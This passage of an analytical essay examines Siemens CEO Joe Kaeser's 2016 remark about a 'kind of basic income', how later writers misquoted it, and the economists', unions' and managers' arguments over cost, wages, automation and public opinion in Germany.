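Siemens had a stake in this. In the same speech, Kaeser described it as the world's number one in automation and put its revenue from software and digital services at about 4.3 billion euros, 12% more than the year before. A company in that business benefits if the public believes that somebody will look after the people who lose out to automation, and it benefits more if the state pays. This does not show that Kaeser was insincere, and it has no bearing on whether his argument was right, but it is a reason to ask what he thought companies should contribute.

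Kaeser still addressed the government in his comment on the federal election of September 2017, *Kommentar Joe Kaeser zu den Ergebnissen der Bundestagswahl* (Kaeser, 2017). He asked the next coalition to invest in digital technology, schools, apprenticeships and, above all, further training for people already at work. He wanted to combine "Industrie 4.0", the German name for digitised manufacturing, with a "Social Market Economy 2.0". He left the second term undefined. It could in principle have included a new form of income support, but he did not mention basic income. He also described the success of the far-right AfD as a defeat for Germany's elites, who had dismissed its voters as people on the fringes of society.

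That December, during a dispute over site closures, the chairs of Siemens's works councils still described Kaeser as philosophising in public about elites and unconditional basic incomes in IG Metall's *Offener Brief an die Siemens-Familie* (2017).

Kaeser's language about technology grew stronger in these years. In a World Economic Forum article, he called the current industrial revolution "the greatest transformation human civilization has ever known". *The world is changing. Here's how companies must adapt* (DSC, 2019) quotes the article at length. In July 2018 he warned of mass unemployment in the car industry. By the autumn his main worry was a divided society. On 16 October he told a business conference in Toronto that the internet by its nature splits the world into winners and losers, and that addressing this divide was the "single biggest challenge" for company leaders, according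 to *Siemens CEO Joe Kaeser* (Jenkins, 2018).

He also told the executives in Toronto not to wait for governments. "Do politics help us? Absolutely not," he said. This was a marked change from November 2016, when he wanted the state to offset the hardship. If business has to act alone, a national basic income is no longer an option, because a company can train people, hire them or build them housing, but it cannot tax a whole country to pay every inhabitant an income.

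Two weeks later, in Berlin, he gave an example of what business might do. Siemens planned to include homes as well as research facilities when it redeveloped its old industrial site in the city. dpa's *Siemens CEO* (2018) quotes him on the stretch between San Francisco and San Jose, where he saw multibillionaires "whom we all glorify" alongside many people who could work but had no home. He added that even around Munich, people with completely normal jobs had trouble finding reasonable housing.

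The people around Munich in this example have jobs, so they are not the people Kaeser worried about in 2016. A basic income would not obviously help them, because if there are too few flats and every tenant has another 1,000 euros a month, much of the money may go to landlords. Building homes is a better answer to that problem, although one site in Berlin can do little about a national shortage.

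Basic income appears neither in the election comment nor in the reports by Jenkins and dpa. Kaeser may have lost interest in a phrase that had caused trouble, but his later remedies do not replace basic income. Training can reduce the number of people who fall behind. His remark in November 2016, however, was about those who could not keep up at all, the people a course is least likely to help. They would still need an income, and he did not return to the question of how they should get one.

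Kaeser stepped down as chief executive of Siemens in 2021. The World Economic Forum's *Joe Kaeser* lists him as chairman of the supervisory boards of Siemens Energy and Daimler Truck, and introduces an article on the need for a "triad economy" that is social, ecological and market-based. This is again a broad description of an economy, without a plan for paying people in it.

### Was it unavoidable?

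The number of people working in Germany rose from about 43.6 million in 2016 to about 46 million in 2025. Unemployment fell from 2.7 million in 2016 to 2.3 million in 2019, then rose to more than 2.9 million in 2025. The later increase came after a pandemic, a jump in energy prices and several years of weak growth, so attributing it to automation would be rash.

These figures are evidence against the prediction that digitisation would cause mass unemployment within a decade, but much weaker evidence against Kaeser's remark at the summit, which was only that *some* people would fall behind. If one worker in a hundred had become unable to find a job since 2016, that would be roughly 450,000 people, and the increase of 2.4 million in total employment could easily hide them. Part of that increase came from immigration, and an immigrant finding work in Munich does not help a 58-year-old who has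 lost a job in Görlitz. A proper test would track individual workers after their jobs disappeared and count how many found comparable work. The figures also stop at 2025, before the newest AI systems had had much time to affect employment.

Whether Kaeser was right depends mostly on what he meant. If he meant only that people who cannot keep up will get something to live on, he could hardly have been wrong, because there will always be such people and a rich country will nearly always support them. If he meant a new payment clearly more generous than Hartz IV, the *Bürgergeld* of 2023 was at most a small step towards it. Germany has not introduced an unconditional basic income, and the employment figures up to 2025 do not suggest that automation was about to force it to. But Kaeser said "eventually" and gave no date, so this does not prove him wrong.

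## How newspapers, economists and other managers responded

The idea that basic income was a bosses' cause predates Kaeser's remarks. In January 2016, days after the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* printed its interview with Leukert, the economics editor of the paper's Sunday edition responded with a piece headlined "Forget UBI", as translated by the blog Krautland News (2016). According to the blog, the editor called basic income old hat and a sedative for workers whom machines had made obsolete, tied it to Karl Marx, and presented its supporters as mostly top managers in the computer world. The blogger favours basic income and wrote to mock the piece, but admitted it was hard to dismiss the editor's argument that if robots do all of today's work, people will discover new needs that only human work can meet, as they have until now.

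Other publications had also covered basic income that winter. BIEN lists a *Spiegel* article of 25 December 2015 that put the yearly cost of a German basic income at between 530 billion and 1.2 trillion euros, depending on the model. Zeit Online's report on Höttges followed four days later, and at the end of January *Der Spiegel* published a long interview with two advocates of the idea. Daniel Kreutz writes in *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen?* (2018) that sympathisers from the employers' side spoke up more often after the subject reached the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2016.

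Journalists already had a story that Kaeser fitted into when he spoke in November. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which hosted the summit where he spoke, followed its report with a week-long series on basic income. BIEN mentions one article about Werner and other articles that commented on the "kind of basic income" Kaeser thought unavoidable. A month later *Handelsblatt* named Werner and Kaeser as sympathisers in its interview with Höttges. Most journalists would have connected the three men, but their positions were quite different. Werner proposed a payment and a tax to go with it, Höttges could imagine an unconditional payment in a later society, and Kaeser had just declined to demand one.

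Ronald Heinrich of Bündnis Grundeinkommen, a single-issue party for basic income, told BIEN that Kaeser's remarks were a "tipping point" in German media coverage. Heinrich had an interest in that view because his party was two months old and would soon be seeking votes. The evidence for a turning point is thin. BIEN reports a surge of interest, but the coverage it cites comes from the newspaper at whose summit Kaeser spoke. The Roman Herzog Institut dates the growth in German Google searches for unconditional basic income to the Swiss vote of June 2016, five months before Kaeser's remarks. Settling the question would require counting articles published before and after 20 November.

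### How the correction disappeared

Siemens corrected the record by tweet, but many later writers did not take up the correction. Opponents of basic income, like its campaigners, evidently found it useful to cite a famous supporter. The day after the tweet, IG Metall's Siemens site ran the story without the words "a kind of". In February 2017 Sattelberger counted Siemens among the companies whose heads supported basic income. Two months later Hilmar Schneider (2017), in *Das bedingungslose Grundeinkommen*, named the chief executive of Siemens as a prominent supporter. Christoph Butterwegge (2018), in *Keine Gerechtigkeit für niemand*, listed Siemens alongside BMW, SAP and Telekom. In the same year, Kaspar's campaign slides still showed Kaeser demanding "a kind of basic income".

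One of Schneider's footnotes suggests how this happened. It cites the *Süddeutsche* article of 20 November, which appeared two days before the tweet with a headline that presented Kaeser as an advocate of basic income. Schneider also writes that Kaeser claimed digitisation would leave too few jobs for everyone, but Kaeser was reported as saying only that some people would not keep up.

The fullest quotation appears in *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen* (Smolenski, Mohr and Bothfeld, 2018), a working paper for the union IG Metall. It keeps Kaeser's words "a kind of" and includes the reasoning around them. Kaeser said that the country could not wait for people who fell behind, because Germany and Europe would then lose. Society therefore had to make sure that these people were provided for and could see that somebody was there to help them. The paper presents this as the typical case for an unconditional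 basic income, though nothing in the quotation rules out a means test. The quotation does show that Kaeser treated the pace of change as fixed and the income as necessary for keeping up with it.

English-language reports also overstated Höttges's support for basic income. He had asked *Handelsblatt* why an unconditional basic income should not replace the existing system of support. BIEN reported this question as a belief that the government should make the change, though it printed the German sentence underneath. The headline of Futurism's *CEO Argues Universal Basic Income Is Necessary for Social Stability* (2017) is much firmer than the article, in which Höttges admits that he doesn't really know whether basic income is the right idea. He also says that there is "no such thing as a free lunch" and that taxes and social security would have to change as well.

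### Sattelberger on cost and ageing

Sattelberger, a former Telekom board member, was appalled that German company heads were joining what he called a bizarre fan club. He wrote that they had left open what a basic income would cost, who would pay for it, and what kind of society supports people without expecting anything in return.

He was right about the amount, since none of the three serving executives gave a figure. But he was unfair to Höttges about who would pay, because Höttges had named corporate profits two months earlier. Even a 100% tax on all business and property income in Germany, however, would not have covered Werner's proposal of 1,000 euros a month for everyone. Kreutz reports that this income came to about 740 billion euros in 2016. The proposal would cost 984 billion a year.

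Defenders of a basic income can subtract the benefits it would replace from its cost. Smolenski and colleagues did so for a basic income that leaves social insurance in place. Germany spent 176 billion euros on tax-funded support such as Hartz IV, child benefit and housing benefit, but about half of that paid for services, such as youth welfare, that a cash payment does not replace. They calculated a remaining cost of about 910 billion euros a year. Total tax revenue was 705 billion euros, all of which the state needed for other spending.

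Sattelberger's other main objection was that the executives had misjudged the problem, which he thought was underqualified people rather than overintelligent machines. He wrote that over the next decade Germany would lose more jobs through a shrinking workforce than through robots, and that the country therefore had ten years to move people out of routine work and into better-qualified jobs in technology, health and education.

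The decade in his comparison ends in February 2027. More people were working in Germany in 2025 than in 2016, so neither ageing nor robots had reduced total employment by then. His comparison may still hold, because both could have removed jobs that growth elsewhere replaced. It is a fair answer to anyone who expected mass unemployment, but a weaker one to Kaeser, who spoke only of some people falling behind. Sattelberger relied on training for them but did not say what should happen to those it did not help.

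On the welfare system, he was closer to Höttges than his tone suggests. He wanted to separate health and care insurance from employment and to merge basic benefits, housing benefit, child supplements and tax allowances into one. Höttges had also complained about the system's complexity, but they disagreed about whether the state should ask for something in return for its support.

### Schneider on work and automation

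Schneider, a labour economist at the research institute IZA, compared basic income to a lottery in which every ticket wins. One winner can easily live on the prize, but if everybody wins, the winners have to fund the prizes themselves. He then described the effect on a single worker.

The worker in Schneider's example earns 15 euros an hour, pays 30% of it in tax and contributions, and prefers a 40-hour week. This worker makes roughly 2,600 euros a month before deductions and 1,820 after. If the worker also receives 1,000 euros a month from outside the economy, the preferred week falls to 24 hours, because an extra euro matters less to someone who already has more. Schneider then raises taxes to fund the scheme until a full-time worker again ends up with 1,820 euros a month. Since 1,000 of that is basic income, full-time work adds only 820 euros, or 4.73 euros an hour instead of 10.50. Schneider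 concludes that the preferred week would fall almost to zero, and people who don't work pay no income tax to fund the scheme.

The fall in hourly reward follows from simple arithmetic and is a serious problem for any basic income that relies on taxing wages. Schneider's figure of 16 fewer working hours a week, however, depends on the preferences he assumes for his worker. In the German trial of 2021 to 2024, recipients worked only 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. Schneider had warned in advance that such trials would show little, and he was right that they cannot test the effect of the tax, but this one does not support his figure.

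His example also assumes a worker with only a wage and no claim to benefits. Under Hartz IV, someone who earned between 100 and 1,000 euros a month lost 80 cents of benefit for each additional euro. Schneider's tax would take about 68 cents, so the poorest workers would keep slightly more of what they earned. The tax would hurt people in ordinary full-time jobs, who at present keep 70 cents and would keep 32. They pay most of the tax, so his objection holds, but for a narrower group than he suggests.

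Schneider also had some evidence from simulations. The German Council of Economic Experts had estimated that the basic income plan of Dieter Althaus, a Christian Democratic state premier, would leave a funding gap of 227 billion euros a year, even though the payment was modest. Part of the gap came from tax cuts in the plan, but IZA calculated that nearly half of the overall effect came from people changing their behaviour.

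He was most dismissive of fears about automation. He wrote that technology had always destroyed jobs but had never reduced employment overall, and that people overlook this because they can name the jobs a machine will replace but cannot picture the ones that will follow. This is a good explanation of why forecasts of mass unemployment sound convincing, and German employment up to 2025 supports his view. But his account of artificial intelligence is outdated. He described it as little more than a large increase in storage capacity and expected it to remain incapable of creative and social work for the foreseeable future. AI systems have since learned to write programs, make pictures and hold long conversations. Without that account, his case depends on the assumption that new jobs will make up for lost ones as they have in the past.

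Some supporters of basic income also disliked the automation argument. In *Grundeinkommen verschärft Ungleichheit*, a blog post from the summer of 2016, Sascha Liebermann objected that anyone who justifies a basic income by forecasting job losses would have to abolish it if the forecast proved wrong. He wanted it for the autonomy it gives people, regardless of automation. This is a better argument, but neither Kaeser nor Leukert is on record as having made it.

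### The left and the fear of lower wages

Critics on the left suspected that the executives wanted to dismantle the welfare state. They could quote Straubhaar, who told the magazine *Capital* in February 2017 that a basic income would in principle completely replace the welfare state. Smolenski and colleagues reprint the passage as an example of what market liberals wanted.

Kreutz argued that much of this would happen even if nobody intended it. At present a full-time wage has to cover at least the cost of living. Once the state guarantees that cost, employers can say it is no longer their responsibility and cut wages by the amount of the basic income. Social insurance contributions are a percentage of wages, so they would fall too, and so would pensions and unemployment benefit. Health care does not get cheaper when wages drop, so the state would have to cover the shortfall with tax money.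 Employers have to pay half of the contributions, but they would not have to pay half of those taxes.

Werner agreed that wages would fall by about the amount of the payment, but he expected competition to pass the gain on to customers. Employers probably could not cut wages by the full amount, though. A cashier who takes home 1,500 euros a month, for example, is 770 euros better off than she would be on Hartz IV, which IG Metall says averages 730 euros including housing. If she gets a basic income of 1,000 euros and her pay drops to 500, working leaves her only 500 euros better off, and no official can penalise her for leaving. Some cashiers would quit, and the shop would have to offer more. Schneider expected that hardly anyone would still do badly paid work and that employers would have to pay more for it, which is incompatible with Kreutz's view if both are applied to the same job. Schneider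 also worried about the effect on prices.

The danger Kreutz describes is greater if the payment is low. With only the 600 euros from Straubhaar's older plan and no unemployment insurance, the cashier would have to take nearly any offer. This is why Ronald Blaschke (2017), in *Utopie mit Sprengkraft*, defended basic income from the left by distinguishing two kinds of model. The market-liberal kind pays too little to live on and comes with weaker protection against dismissal and no minimum wage. The kind he calls emancipatory pays around 1,100 euros, keeps a minimum wage, shortens working hours and extends social insurance to everybody. Smolenski and colleagues answered that the generous models have no realistic chance, so campaigning for them would in practice help the low-paying ones. This is a guess about politics, but their cost figures make it somewhat more plausible.

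Only Werner had published enough to show where he stood in this dispute. Höttges wanted higher taxes on profits, which is not a typical market-liberal demand, but he did not say which benefits would be abolished. The charge that Leukert and Kaeser wanted to dismantle the welfare state lacks evidence, because neither is known to have named a benefit he wanted to abolish.

The political scientist Butterwegge argued that if machines produce a growing share of wealth, the state should keep the existing social insurance but charge employers' contributions on everything a firm produces, not just on wages. This would address Höttges's worry about lost contributions without a basic income. It would do less for the unpaid carers Höttges also had in mind, since insurance mainly protects people who have had a job.

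### Motives and the job cuts of 2017

Sattelberger accused Silicon Valley of using basic income as a social mask, so that the public would bear the consequences of its business. Straubhaar took a kinder view of the managers. He thought heads of leading digital companies favoured an unconditional basic income because they saw every day how machines made even qualified work superfluous. Their experience counts as evidence, but they also sold the technology and so had reason to overrate it.

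Höttges was open about wanting social peace, and Futurism quotes him describing the alternative as "an era of radicalization, fanaticism, and terrorism". Straubhaar had been blunter in a 2005 interview that Blaschke cites, saying that a basic income lets high earners and capitalists get on with their work undisturbed. Left-wing critics can read this as a confession. But a measure meant to keep the peace can still be worth having. Blaschke points out that Bismarck's social insurance was meant to pacify workers, and IG Metall now defends that insurance against basic income.

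The suspicion that employers wanted the state to pay for their layoffs grew sharper a year after the summit, when Siemens announced on 16 November 2017 that it would cut about 6,900 jobs worldwide, mainly in its power and gas division, as Clean Energy Wire reports. Siemens had also announced large profits and a higher dividend. Clean Energy Wire's *Siemens must have more ideas than closing plants* (2017) quotes Detlef Esslinger of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, who wrote that a company with a profit of six billion euros "should have more ideas than simply closing plants". His complaint there is about the closures, not basic income.

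Kaeser defended himself by pointing out that Siemens had hired 5,200 people in Germany the year before and planned to continue at that rate. It would therefore hire about 16,000 people over about three years, while cutting 2,900 jobs in its German power plant business. The 16,000 presumably includes replacements for people who retire or leave, and the new jobs would not help turbine builders who don't qualify for them.

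Weak demand for gas turbines caused these cuts, so they are not evidence for or against what Kaeser had said about automation. Paying 1,000 euros a month to 2,900 people would cost roughly 35 million euros a year, or 0.6% of Siemens's profit. Siemens could have afforded that itself, which strengthens Esslinger's complaint, but the saving is too small to explain why its chief executive would talk about a basic income.

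A speaker's motives matter most when listeners cannot check the claim. Anyone can check whether profits would cover the cost of a basic income, but in 2016 hardly anybody outside Telekom and SAP could check how many jobs the companies' software was about to replace. Their commercial interest was therefore a good reason to doubt what they said about job losses. Critics had interests too. IG Metall's critique openly states that a basic income would threaten the basis of union power, though this does not make its calculations less correct.

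### Public opinion

Philanthropy Impact's *Universal consensus on unconditional basic income* reports that surveys in spring 2016, shortly before the Swiss vote, found a majority of Germans in favour of a basic income, and that support had grown since 2015. Kaeser cannot have caused that increase, because he had not yet spoken on the subject. Höttges and Leukert had, but so had the Swiss campaigners, and we cannot tell from the increase alone whether respondents had heard of any of them.

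The wording of the question can also change the result considerably. Smolenski and colleagues cite a poll that the market research company Splendid Research carried out in October and November 2017. After reading a definition of unconditional basic income, 58% of respondents were in favour. Support was 64% when the definition stressed the advantages and 46% when it stressed the disadvantages. A shift of several points between two polls with different questions is therefore no evidence that anyone changed their mind.

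People can also support basic income in a survey without voting for it. Bündnis Grundeinkommen won 0.2% of the vote in the federal election of September 2017, weeks before the Splendid poll. Most people who liked the idea presumably chose a party for other reasons. To find out whether the executives persuaded anybody, a pollster would have to show their remarks to a random half of the respondents and compare the two halves' answers.
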